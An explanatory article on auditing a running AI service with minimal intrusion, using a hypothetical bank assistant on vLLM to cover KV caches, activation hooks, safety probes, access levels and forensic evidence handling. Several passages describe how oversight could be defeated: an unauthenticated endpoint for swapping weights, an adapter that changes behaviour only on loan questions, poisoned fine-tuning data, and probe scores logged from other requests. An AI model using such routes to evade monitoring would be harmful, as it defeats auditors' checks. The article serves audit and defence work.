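# Inspecting deployed AI systems for audit with minimal intrusion

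## What there is to inspect in a running AI system

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system meets a stated requirement, such as a legal rule or a safety claim its operator has published. Most such checks happen before release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that benchmark tests at that stage give a narrow view, because a modern AI system is rarely a single model. Users interact with a deployment, which is the model together with the software, hardware, prompts, data stores and settings used to serve it. An auditor can inspect a deployment while it runs by reading its configuration, its caches and even the numbers its model computes. Because the system is answering users at the same time, inspecting it can slow it down, change its answers or expose what those users wrote.

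A hypothetical bank runs its customer assistant on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights (the numbers set during training). The model has 32 layers and represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers. The bank runs it on one Nvidia H100 accelerator with vLLM, an open-source inference engine, which is software that runs a model, groups users' requests and manages memory. An auditor wants to know whether the model that answers customers is the one the bank approved, and whether the bank's safety probe checks every request, as the bank claims. A probe is a small classifier that reads numbers from inside the model and returns a score. This one scores how likely a request is to be harmful.

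### One request, from question to log

When a customer asks a bank's AI assistant why a fee appeared on her March statement, the bank's application builds a prompt for the model that combines her question with the system prompt (the bank's standing instructions to the assistant), the earlier turns of the conversation, and a few passages found by searching the bank's document store, perhaps from the current fee schedule. If the bank later edits that schedule, the same question can produce a different prompt, so the auditor needs the document store as it stood at the time of the request.

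The prompt then reaches vLLM. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the next steps, based on the engine's code as of August 2025. The server splits the text into tokens, gives the request an identifier and an arrival time, and puts it in a queue. A scheduler picks the requests for the next step, and the engine joins all of their tokens into one long "super sequence". Position numbers and masks ensure that each customer's tokens draw only on that customer's own text. Engines batch requests because moving the weights through the chip takes time, and one pass can serve the whole batch. After each step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join. An auditor will therefore find one customer's numbers in the same arrays as everyone else's, and can separate them only by using the engine's bookkeeping.

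Now the model does its work. In the first phase it processes the whole prompt at once; after that it produces the answer one token at a time. At each layer it computes a new vector of 4,096 numbers for every token it is processing, along with many intermediate results. These vectors are the activations. Part of each layer is attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on the tokens before it. From the vector *x* of each token the layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output for token *i* is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

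*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), *d* is the length of the vectors and *j* runs from 1 to *i*.

Every new token therefore needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The engine keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. In the bank's model, each layer has 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of size 128. One token takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes per layer, or 128 KiB over 32 layers. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced vLLM, gives 800 KB per token for an older 13-billion-parameter model. The bank's cache is therefore compact per token, but it is large in total. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, vLLM by default uses 90% of the accelerator's memory for weights, activations and cache together, which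 is 72 GB of the H100's 80 GB. The weights occupy about 16 GB, and the remainder has room for roughly 400,000 tokens of cached conversation.

The engine does not keep activations as it keeps cache entries. For a single token, the output vectors of all 32 layers take up 256 KiB, twice the size of the token's cache entry. The engine does not need most of these vectors once the next layer has run, so it reuses their memory immediately. Anyone who wants the activations has to copy them out during the forward pass or recompute them later.

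Cache entries last longer. vLLM stores them in blocks of 16 tokens, and when a request ends, it marks the blocks as free without wiping them. If a later request begins with the same text, the engine reuses the old blocks. This feature, called prefix caching, is on by default. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, when a request needs space, the engine takes the least recently used free block first. On the bank's server, about 200 new conversations of 2,000 tokens each would push out everything that nobody had reused. If there were few requests overnight, the afternoon's conversations might still be in the cache.

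At the end of each pass, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the engine samples one token according to settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is. When the choice is random, the approved model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer gives an auditor only weak evidence that the model has changed.

Some outputs are tool calls, which the application reads as instructions to run a program. To explain the fee, the assistant may need the customer's transactions. The application looks them up, adds them to the prompt and sends the model a second request. The customer sees one question and one answer, but the engine has handled two requests. This makes "every request" in the bank's claim ambiguous, because a probe that reads only the customer's first message never scores the text the tool returned.

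The probe has to read activations while they exist. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that mainstream engines routinely expose memory use, errors and timing but offer only limited ways to extract internal values such as activations. If the bank's probe works as described, somebody has added code to the deployment to supply it with activations. The auditor can look for this code, which is probably a hook, meaning code that copies out the values passing through a chosen point in the model.

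Finally, an auditor can inspect the logs, which may hold less than an outsider would expect. vLLM does not log requests or outputs unless the operator turns logging on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a widely used standard for monitoring records, recommends recording the model's name and the number of tokens but makes recording the chat history optional. A bank that accepted these defaults would have no text from any conversation in its logs. The model's name in those logs comes from the software's settings, so it would stay the same if someone replaced the weights.

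| What exists | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, document store | Until the bank edits them | Staff who run the application |
| Assembled prompt | One request, unless something logs it | The application and the engine |
| Weights in memory | Until a restart or an update | Administrators of the server |
| Activations | A fraction of one pass | Code inside the engine |
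| KV cache | The request, then until eviction | Code inside the engine |
| Token scores | One step, unless the caller asks for them | Code inside the engine; the caller on request |
| Tool results | As long as the tool's own records | Staff of the system behind the tool |
| Logs | As long as the bank's retention rule allows | Staff with access to the logs |

Forensic examiners rank evidence by how soon it disappears, in what they call the order of volatility. In a running AI system, activations come first because they are gone within a fraction of a second, and documents come last because they may sit unchanged for years.

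The last column of the table assumes a well-configured server. vLLM's *Security* warns that the engine's API key, a password for programs, protects only some of its web addresses. One address that updates the model's weights works without the key, so unless the bank blocks it, anyone who can reach the server over the network may be able to change the model while it runs. Operators can also allow adapters (small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour) to be loaded at run time, though this is off by default. Proof that the bank started the server with the approved model therefore does not settle the auditor's first question. Another address returns the server's detailed configuration, which an auditor would want to read, but it exists only in a development mode that vLLM tells operators never to enable in production, so a well-run bank will not have it.

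### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An auditor may be given one of three levels of access. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds the logs, prompts and data stores. White-box access adds the weights and activations.

Terms such as "grey-box access" come from software testing and people use them loosely, so an audit report that uses them should say what the auditor saw. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count token probabilities and some activations as grey-box, and put documentation, source code and deployment details in a separate "outside-the-box" category. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also allow some activations at the grey level. They grade information separately from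 access to the model, counting the system prompt as minimal disclosure, sampling settings as substantial, and the design of the code that builds prompts and manages an agent's loop as comprehensive. For a live deployment, distinguishing stored records from computed numbers makes more sense, because the auditor can copy a log without touching the engine but needs code inside it to read live activations.

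Researchers disagree about how much auditors can learn from black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee is too strong because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. They also object that black-box access prevents an auditor from studying an input or output filter separately from the model.

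The second objection is decisive for the bank's probe. Suppose the auditor sends a hundred harmful requests and the assistant declines them all. The probe may have blocked them, or the probe may have been off and the model refused on its own, and the customer could see the same answer either way. With grey-box access, the auditor could check whether the log has a probe score for each request. But even a complete set of scores doesn't prove that they were computed from those requests' activations. To confirm that, the auditor needs the activations themselves.

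In practice, few outsiders can inspect a model's internals. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams usually have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and outside researchers and users have black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that an auditor who cannot get access to a model's internals might negotiate for more data or computing power instead.

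Charnock and colleagues warn that deeper access makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model or steal its weights, which gives companies a reason to limit it. The bank has less to fear from this because Meta publishes the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The bank's main confidential information is what its customers wrote, and grey-box access already exposes that.

### What counts as intrusion

Intrusion is any change an inspection makes to the system's outputs, speed, stored state or exposure of confidential data. All four kinds can occur on the bank's server.

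A hook can change a model's output by interfering with its arithmetic. Yu and colleagues tested hooks at different points in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, running on vLLM. Most left the output identical to the last bit. Hooks on the query and key vectors changed it when the model used two-byte numbers, but not when it used four-byte numbers. vLLM normally merges neighbouring operations and can carry intermediate results between them at higher precision. A hook between merged operations forces the result into memory in the shorter format, which rounds it. The rounding differences are small, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. The bank also uses two-byte numbers, so its auditor can expect hooks between layers to be safer than hooks on queries and keys, but would have to test that on the bank's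 own model.

Copying takes time, so it slows the system. Yu and colleagues' capture tool, DMI-Lib, slowed offline batch work by 0.4% to 6.8%, and online serving under moderate load by about 6% on average. These are the developers' own measurements of a tool they designed for low overhead. They report that comparable methods add 2 to 15 times as much latency, so an auditor who uses an ordinary hook should expect a slowdown of more than 6%.

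An auditor changes the system's stored state even by only asking questions. A test prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 125 cache blocks. Unless the prompt repeats text already in the cache, the engine takes these blocks from the front of the free queue and evicts any earlier text they held, which destroys evidence about earlier requests. According to vLLM, prefix caching does not change the model's outputs, so a customer whose text was evicted gets the same answer but waits longer for the first word.

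Batching weakens confidentiality. A hook that copies the tokens of a whole batch copies the messages of every customer in it, including messages unrelated to the audit. The auditor can filter those out only after they have been copied.

Every inspection of a live system intrudes in at least one of the four ways. Sending a query uses the accelerator and the cache. Capturing activations requires running code during the pass and moving data that the engine would otherwise have discarded. Reading old logs doesn't affect the engine, but it exposes customers' words to someone who had not seen them before. Rerunning recorded requests on a separate machine spares the live service almost entirely, but somebody must first export those requests. Avoiding one effect often makes another worse or loses evidence. For example, a capture tool can protect speed by dropping data when the connection is full,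 but the resulting gaps can prevent an auditor from confirming that the probe checked every request.

An auditor can realistically aim to keep the inspection's effect on the system small, and to measure and record that effect. The record matters as much as the size, because the bank may dispute the findings. If the auditor reports that the probe missed 40 requests on Tuesday, the bank can reply that the inspection caused the misses, and neither side can settle the point without measurements from before and during the inspection.

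## How device forensics works, and where a running AI service differs

The bank might object that the examination itself produced the finding. Examiners of computers and phones have long faced the same objection, and they answer it by stopping the device, copying everything on it and working only on the copy. An auditor can rarely do that to a service that is answering customers. But examiners also wrote rules for machines they could not stop, and those rules apply to AI better than the standard method does.

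### Copying a laptop

Suppose the bank suspects that one of its engineers replaced the assistant's weights, and hands his work laptop to a forensic examiner. She follows the *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2006.

Before touching the laptop, she notes or photographs what is on the screen. She then unplugs the network cable or disables the wireless adapter so that nobody can change the laptop's contents remotely. However, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an internet standard often cited as RFC 3227, warns that an attacker may have installed a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when the machine loses its connection. If the examiner wants anything from the laptop's memory, she has to copy it now, because turning off the power erases it.

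With the laptop shut down, she connects its drive to her own computer through a write blocker, a device that passes read commands and blocks write commands. Without it, her computer could alter the evidence before she opens any files. Portland State University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media* notes that the operating system may, for example, mount the drive automatically, finish half-completed changes it finds in the drive's journal, or start indexing the files for search.

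Next she makes a bit stream image, which copies every bit on the drive. An ordinary backup copies only the files the operating system lists. The image also includes free space and slack space (the unused remainder of a block that a file only partly fills), where pieces of deleted files often survive. If the engineer deleted the substitute weights last week, the image may still hold some of them.

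To check the copy, the examiner uses a hash, a short number that a program computes from data and that changes completely if even one bit changes. NIST's procedure takes three hashes: one of the original drive before copying, one of the copy, and one of the original again afterwards. The copy is exact if its hash matches the original's, and the copying did not alter the drive if the original's hash is the same before and after. NIST's guide names MD5 and SHA-1, but researchers have since learned to construct different files with the same hash under either function, so examiners use stronger ones such as SHA-256.

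The examiner puts the original in secure storage. She keeps one master copy and works on a second copy, because even opening a file can change its recorded access time. If she damages the working copy, she makes a new one from the master. An expert hired by the engineer can start from the same image and check every step.

Matching hashes show only that the copy equals the drive as it was when the examiner hashed it. They do not show who put a file there, or whether someone removed files before she received the drive. The method also needs the stored data to stay unchanged, and on modern drives it does not always do so. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2025), in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing*, point out that solid-state drives have become so active that acquisition in the classical sense is no longer possible. Once such a drive has power,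 its own controller can erase deleted data, and a write blocker on the cable does not prevent this.

### What the rules allow when the evidence has to change

The best-known rules on altering evidence are in the *Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (2012) from the Association of Chief Police Officers (ACPO), a former body of senior British police officers. Its first principle is that police should not change data on which a court may later rely. But someone who finds it necessary to access the original data may do so if they are competent and can explain in evidence why they did it and what effect it had. The guide also asks for a record good enough for an independent third party to repeat the work and get the same result, and it makes the person in charge of the investigation responsible for compliance.

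Under ISO/IEC 27037, the international standard on collecting and preserving digital evidence, examiners should be able to justify what they did. The standard distinguishes repeatability (getting the same result with the same tools under the same conditions) from reproducibility (getting the same result with different tools).

Brezinski and Killalea turn these principles into instructions. Examiners should collect first, starting with whatever will disappear soonest, and analyse later. They should not shut the machine down until collection is complete. They should run their own tools from read-only media, because an attacker may have replaced the programs on the machine. They should write down each step with its time, and record how far the machine's clock is from the correct time. They should also respect privacy by keeping collected information from anyone who would not normally see it.

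According to NIST, almost every action on a live machine, whether by a person or the operating system, changes some of the data in memory. On most systems, even a program that copies memory has to occupy some of the memory it is copying. NIST therefore recommends keeping these changes small. An examiner should know beforehand how each tool alters the system, keep a hash of the tool, and record the exact command used to run it. The criteria for deciding whether to collect live data at all should be set before an incident, because there may be little time to think during one.

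When staff discover an incident and find that logging was off, they may want to turn it on to record what happens next. NIST warns that this could alter evidence and alert an attacker, and asks staff to consider the effect and document what they do. The bank's auditor will also be tempted to turn on logging in vLLM, which does not log requests by default. Doing so creates written records of customers' conversations that did not exist before and, if it requires a restart, empties the cache.

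NIST also accepts that the method should be proportionate to the need. An examiner who needs files from one user's home directory on a critical server with hundreds of users can copy them without taking the server down. The copying may slow the server, and some files may change before she can verify them. NIST advises against making a bit-for-bit copy of a whole physical drive on a live system, because the drive's contents change constantly and nobody can validate the result.

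### Copying memory while the machine runs

Live memory acquisition is the part of device forensics closest to inspecting an AI service. The examiner wants data that exists only while the machine is on, so she has to copy it as other programs keep changing it. Vömel and Freiling (2012), in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*, proposed three criteria for judging such a copy, which examiners call a memory image or snapshot:

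- *Correctness*: the image contains every region of memory, each with exactly the value it had when the tool copied it.
- *Atomicity*: if the image contains the effect of some event, it also contains the cause.
- *Integrity*: no region changed between the start of the acquisition and the moment the tool copied that region.

An image can be correct and still show something that never happened. Ottmann (2022) explained this in a talk, using the example of a list to which the operating system adds an entry. Suppose the list shows which programs are running. Its entries are in one page (a small unit of memory), and a second page holds a pointer to the newest entry. At the start, the pointer leads to slot 4, and slot 5 contains leftover data about a program that has ended.

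The tool copies the first page. The operating system then starts a backup program, writes its details into slot 5 and moves the pointer to slot 5. Finally the tool copies the second page.

| | Slot 5 describes | Pointer leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Machine at the start | The ended program | Slot 4 |
| Machine after the new entry | The backup program | Slot 4 |
| Machine after the pointer moves | The backup program | Slot 5 |
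| Memory image | The ended program | Slot 5 |

The image shows the ended program as running and the backup program as absent, a state the machine was never in. A hash would not reveal this error, since it can only show that the image has not been changed since the tool made it.

Let *m*(*r*, *t*) be the value in region *r* at time *t*. The tool starts at time τ and copies the value *v*ᵣ from each region *r* at its own time *t*ᵣ. The image is correct if *v*ᵣ = *m*(*r*, *t*ᵣ) for every region, as it is in the example. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling define a stricter test, quasi-instantaneous consistency, which requires a single time *t* at which *v*ᵣ = *m*(*r*, *t*) for every region, so that freezing the machine at that time would have given the same image. The example fails this test because the copied slot matches the machine only before the backup program starts, and the copied pointer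 matches only after it starts.

They also relax integrity to *v*ᵣ = *m*(*r*, τ), which allows a region to change during the acquisition if the image records the value it had at the start. An acquisition program could therefore overwrite some memory for its own use if it had saved the old contents first. Any image that meets this condition is also quasi-instantaneous, because every value in it matches the contents of memory at τ.

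Several experiments have measured flaws in real memory images. Ottmann and colleagues describe a 2013 test by Vömel and Stüttgen of three acquisition tools. All three were correct, but as many as 75% of memory pages may have violated atomicity. That figure is an upper bound because tracing every cause and effect in the machine was impractical. The test machine also had no more than 2 GB of memory. In 2019 Pagani and colleagues found inconsistencies in more than 80% of the images they analysed. They tried ten times to reconstruct the chain of function calls that a program was in the middle of, and succeeded only once. After they changed the tool to copy the most important pages first, the reconstructions were correct.

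Later work gives little reason to think these were unlucky cases. In *As if Time Had Stopped*, Ottmann, Cengiz and colleagues (2023) placed a test program in memory to detect inconsistencies and found that images of running machines can be quasi-instantaneous but usually are not. *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025) goes further, concluding that copying memory gradually gives "a completely untrustworthy picture" of its state. That is too sweeping for some purposes, because the study counted errors in pointers and operating system structures, which link one place in memory to another. A customer's sentence that fits inside a single page can still be copied intact, though the examiner may be unable to tell whose it is.

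This is the error to worry about on the bank's server. A cached block is in the accelerator's memory, but the engine's record of which request owns the block is in the host computer's ordinary memory, so the auditor has to copy both. Suppose she first copies a block that contains customer A's text. If A's conversation ends and the engine gives the block to customer B before she copies the ownership record, her evidence will attribute A's words to B.

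The surest way to get a consistent copy of a machine's memory is to freeze the machine first. According to Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) compared acquisition methods by atomicity and integrity and found that those that freeze the system did best. An operator can pause a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on a real one) while copying its memory, but few production services can tolerate a long pause. Copy-on-write lets the machine keep running. The software that runs the virtual machine blocks all writes to memory, and when a program tries to change a page, it copies the old page before allowing the write. The finished image shows the memory as it was when the copying began. An auditor cannot assume that this mechanism also covers an accelerator's memory, which is separate from the machine's ordinary memory.

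The gap between two forward passes, when no layer is running, is a convenient time to take a consistent copy of an inference engine's memory. Copying all 72 GB that vLLM manages would take about three seconds at a hypothetical 25 GB per second, and pausing the engine for that long would make every customer wait. Without a pause, at 20 milliseconds per pass, the engine would complete about 150 passes during the copy, which would then mix data from many different moments. But one conversation of 2,000 tokens occupies only 250 MiB of cache, which takes about a hundredth of a second to copy, so an auditor who requests only that conversation can get a consistent copy while disturbing fewer people.

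### A seized laptop and a running service

The examiner can stop the engineer's laptop because she physically has it and nobody else depends on it. She doesn't have physical possession of the assistant, and other people depend on it.

| | The engineer's laptop | The bank's AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The examiner, after seizure | The bank, or a hosting company |
| Can it be stopped? | Yes | Briefly at best; stopping the engine loses activations and cache |
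| Is a full copy possible? | Yes, apart from what a solid-state drive clears by itself | Of files, yes; of the whole running state, rarely |
| What a hash proves | The copy equals the drive | A file equals the approved file, or a capture has not changed since it was made |
| Other people's data | Some, such as messages from contacts | Every customer in the batch and the cache |
| Repeatability | Anyone can examine the same image again | Live values do not come back; a rerun may give a different answer |
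| Dependence on the operator | Low after seizure | High throughout |

The auditor can hash the weights file on the bank's server and compare the result with the hash of the approved release. A match shows that the right file is on the disk, but the engine answers customers from the copy in the accelerator's memory, which may differ from that file. The auditor can't rely on hashing the weights in memory either, because the engine may arrange them differently from the file, and the same weights would then produce a different hash. She would have to compare the values themselves.

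Examining a running AI service is also less repeatable than examining a disk image, where looking up the same file gives the same result each time. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what can affect a rerun of a recorded request: the model version, the preprocessing, the sampling settings and random seed, the document store, the state of any tools, and any routing between models. A different answer on the second run may mean only that one of these changed.

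The bank's control over the service is probably the hardest difference to remove. NIST warns that an intruder may have installed software that feeds false information to forensic tools, so examiners usually bring their own. But here the bank, which is the organisation under audit, provides the server, the accounts and often the staff who run the commands. This matters even if the bank is honest, because an administrator who restarts the engine to install the auditor's tool destroys the cache.

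Device standards are still a sensible starting point. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that NIST's guide and the ISO/IEC standards already cover evidence that disappears or is spread over several systems, but argue that AI investigations need extensions to cover weights, prompts, retrieved documents, records of tool calls and settings that change while the system is in use.

### Which evidence disappears first

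Brezinski and Killalea's order of volatility runs from the processor's registers and cache through memory, temporary files and disk to archival media. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a counterpart for AI systems, with nine levels that follow the stages of running and training a model.

| Level | Evidence | What it takes to recover it | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: activations, KV cache, requests in progress | Usually capture code installed before the event | Whatever the probe's hook keeps, if there is a hook |
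| 2 | The assembled prompt, with system prompt and retrieved text | Logging or interception as the prompt reaches the model | Nothing, on default settings |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A network capture or proxy that is already running | The lookup of the customer's transactions |
| 4 | Host memory: the serving process and agent software | A memory image, though tools read AI structures poorly | vLLM's record of who owns each cache block |
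| 5 | Serving and inference logs | A copy, if the operator turned logging on | Perhaps only the model's name and token counts |
| 6 | Document and vector stores | A snapshot, which dates as the store changes | The fee schedules |
| 7 | Agent traces, tool-call records and agent memory | A copy, if the software kept them | The transaction system's own records |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | A copy, for whoever holds them | The weights file, which Meta also publishes |
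| 9 | Training data and its history | The developer's cooperation | With Meta |

The two researchers conclude from their ranking that the organisation that first notices the harm is often the one least able to find the cause. Evidence at the top of the ranking usually survives only if somebody installed logging or capture before the event. Evidence at the bottom, which often explains most about a model's behaviour, usually stays with the provider.

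They illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial advice firm's assistant, which runs on another company's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks. The firm can collect its logs, prompts and documents, and uses them to show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The model's provider can search the fine-tuning data (examples used to adjust a model after its main training), and links the steering to poisoned examples there. A regulator has only transcripts and the version names that the firm and the provider report, and the provider has updated the model by the time the regulator investigates. The researchers rate the provider's conclusion as high confidence, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low. Because the case is invented, it shows how access could limit each party, but not how often this happens in real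 investigations.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their whole workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and say that nobody has evaluated it on a set of real investigations. The ranking already needs two changes to fit the bank's server.

The top level groups activations with the KV cache, but on a quiet server cached blocks can outlast activations by hours. They can also outlast the assembled prompt, so at the bank, level 2 may disappear before part of level 1. An auditor who arrives in the evening could still find the keys and values computed from the afternoon's prompts, even if the logs have no record of the prompts themselves.

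The weights also belong at two levels, because the file on disk is as durable as level 8 suggests but the copy in the accelerator's memory disappears at the next restart. If somebody has altered that copy while the engine was running, it is the only evidence of what customers were talking to, so an auditor who suspects such a change should examine the loaded weights before anyone restarts the server.

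Neither change contradicts the idea of a ranking. Brezinski and Killalea tell examiners to work out the order for each system they examine, and offer theirs only as an example. Collecting strictly by rank also has a drawback, since the cache at level 1 and the ownership record at level 4 are copied at different times. When data make sense only together, copying them at the same moment matters more than their ranks.

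Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish forensics, which begins after an incident and has to produce findings that can withstand a challenge in court or before a regulator, from auditing, which is forward-looking and happens before deployment. An audit of a running service falls between the two. An auditor trying to find out whether the bank's probe checked every request last Tuesday depends, like a forensic examiner, on what somebody happened to record. If the audit covers next Tuesday instead, she can agree on the capture in advance, test it and have it running on Monday night. This lets her collect the evidence that is hardest to recover afterwards, but it requires adding code to the live system. When the requirement allows a choice, auditing a future period gives much stronger evidence than reconstructing a past one.

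### Where device methods still work

Many people run language models on their own computers, where the classical method works with little change. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three popular programs for this: Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. He installed each on Windows and on Linux in clean virtual machines, and copied the disk before and after use so that he could trace every new file to the program. For the main test, he entered the same ten prompts on each system, shut it down normally and searched the disk image for the prompts.

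LM Studio had stored all ten prompts and answers, with times, model names and settings. Ollama had saved to a file all ten prompts typed at its command line, but none of the answers. That file does not record prompts that other programs send. With llama.cpp, the examiner could recover prompts typed as part of the command that started the program, because the operating system's command history kept them. When the user chatted interactively, the disk held none of the prompts. Murtuza concludes that a memory image may then be the only source, but the ten-prompt test did not measure how well prompts can be recovered from one.

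Ollama also records the SHA-256 hash of each file in a model. If the engineer in the earlier example had tried out the substitute weights in Ollama, the examiner could use these hashes to identify the exact version he had downloaded, even if he had renamed it. That would show that the model was on his laptop, but to show that he used it, she would need the prompt history or the server log, which records when the program loaded a model.

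Murtuza excluded cloud services and servers shared by many users, and assumed that the suspect had not encrypted the disk or wiped files. The programs he studied are also unusually easy to examine, because each computer has one main user and two of the three programs save conversations or prompts as ordinary files. The bank's server, like llama.cpp in interactive mode, writes no prompts to disk on default settings. But some of the bank's evidence is in ordinary files. The auditor can copy and hash the weights file, the engine's settings, the system prompt and an export of the document store, much as an examiner would copy files from any live server.

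Memory images can also yield entire models. In *AI Psychiatry* (USENIX Security, 2024), Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues recovered 30 models from images of ordinary and accelerator memory and ran them again on another machine. The technique is intended for models that keep learning after deployment, whose current version may exist only in memory. It finds the objects that a machine-learning framework (a software library for building and running models) keeps in ordinary memory, and uses them to locate the weights.

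Two years later, Dehghantanha and Homayoun called recovering accelerator memory after an incident "largely aspirational". The apparent conflict comes mainly from differences in what an investigator hopes to find. Weights stay in place while the engine runs, so even a slow copy can capture them correctly unless somebody changes them partway through. Activations last only a fraction of a pass. A cache entry stays the same while a request is using it, but the engine can overwrite it afterwards. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also report that software for reading AI frameworks' structures out of a memory image is not yet well supported.

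At the bank, a copy of the loaded weights would be the most direct evidence of which model is answering customers. The auditor can compare them number by number with Meta's published release. The weights contain no customer conversations and should not change while she copies them. The activations that the bank's probe reads, however, are gone before any memory image is complete.

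## Obtaining access and choosing the least that answers the question

The bank is unlikely to give an auditor the contents of its accelerator's memory just because she would find them useful. Her request will be stronger if she can explain why nothing less would answer her question. Each extra level of access shows her more of what customers wrote and often puts more of her code on the live server. But if she accepts too little access, she may disturb the service for a week and still be unable to say whether the bank's claim is true.

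### Matching the question to the access

The table lists the least access needed to settle each of five questions an auditor might ask about the bank's assistant. A question is settled when the bank could not reasonably explain the evidence away.

| Question | Least access that can settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do two groups of customers get different treatment on average? | Black-box, with many test requests | The difference is in the outputs |
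| Which model is the bank serving? | White-box: the weights in the accelerator's memory | Two models can give the same answers to every test |
| Does the probe check every request? | Grey-box records of all requests and scores, plus activations for a sample | A customer sees the same refusal with the probe on or off |
| What caused one bad answer? | Grey-box: the assembled prompt, settings and tool results; the weights only if these do not explain it | The cause may be in a document |
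| Does the model represent something it does not say? | White-box: activations from one layer, on a copy if possible | The text may be the same either way |

Black-box tests can prove that a failure happens but rarely that it does not. If the auditor gets the bank's assistant to reveal another customer's balance even once, she has shown that it can, but if she fails a thousand times, somebody else may still manage it. The same limit applies when she tries to identify the model. She could send identical prompts to the assistant and to her own copy of Llama-3.1-8B. A persistent difference in the answers would show that the two systems differ, though perhaps only in their system prompts. A thousand matching answers would not rule out an adapter that changes the model's behaviour only when someone asks about loans.

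An auditor often needs no access to the model to explain one bad answer. Suppose the assistant told a customer that a fee was $12 when it was $15. If the assembled prompt contains an old fee schedule that lists $12, she has a likely cause and can test it by rerunning the request with the current schedule. If every document in the prompt listed $15, she has to look at the model.

Because Meta publishes the model's weights, the auditor can check the probe using her own copy of the model. She sends some requests of her own among the customers' traffic, computes their activations on her copy, applies the bank's probe to them, and compares the results with the scores in the bank's log. For this she needs the exact prompt that the application built around each of her requests, and the probe's weights, which are about 4,097 numbers for a simple linear probe. She does not need to see any customer's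 message.

If the probe skips a fraction *f* of requests at random, the chance that it scores all *n* of her requests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 5%. So 300 correct scores would be good evidence that the probe misses fewer than 1 request in 100, provided the bank can't recognise her requests and treat them specially. But the bank claims that the probe checks *every* request, and no sample can prove that. She therefore also needs the identifiers of all requests the engine handled, which expose far less than the text would, to match against the identifiers in the score log.

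When researchers say that a model "represents" something, they usually mean that a classifier, or probe, can read it from the activations. For example, a probe might detect that a customer is probably the victim of fraud, even though the assistant answers as if nothing were wrong. This would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model used it.

### Checking the choices against experiments

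*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) measures how much an auditor gains from each of these resources. The researchers simulate an auditor by training a small neural network to do an audit task. They vary how much of the target model the network can access (ℓ), how many queries it gets (*n*) and how many parameters it has (*p*), and record the best score for each combination, *P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*). If a combination with little access and many queries scores as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

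One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups, *A* = 0 and *A* = 1, as measured by the gap between its average predictions *f*(*x*):

Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. Giving the auditing network more access reduced its average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while giving it more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the network was large enough to use them. This supports black-box access for the question about groups of customers, since the gap is a property of the outputs.

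Access made much more difference when the simulated developer cheated. For some queries, the developer returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible, and the network had to detect the swap. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the network stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The bank could cheat in a similar way by logging a probe score computed from some other request, so the experiment supports asking for activations as well as the log.

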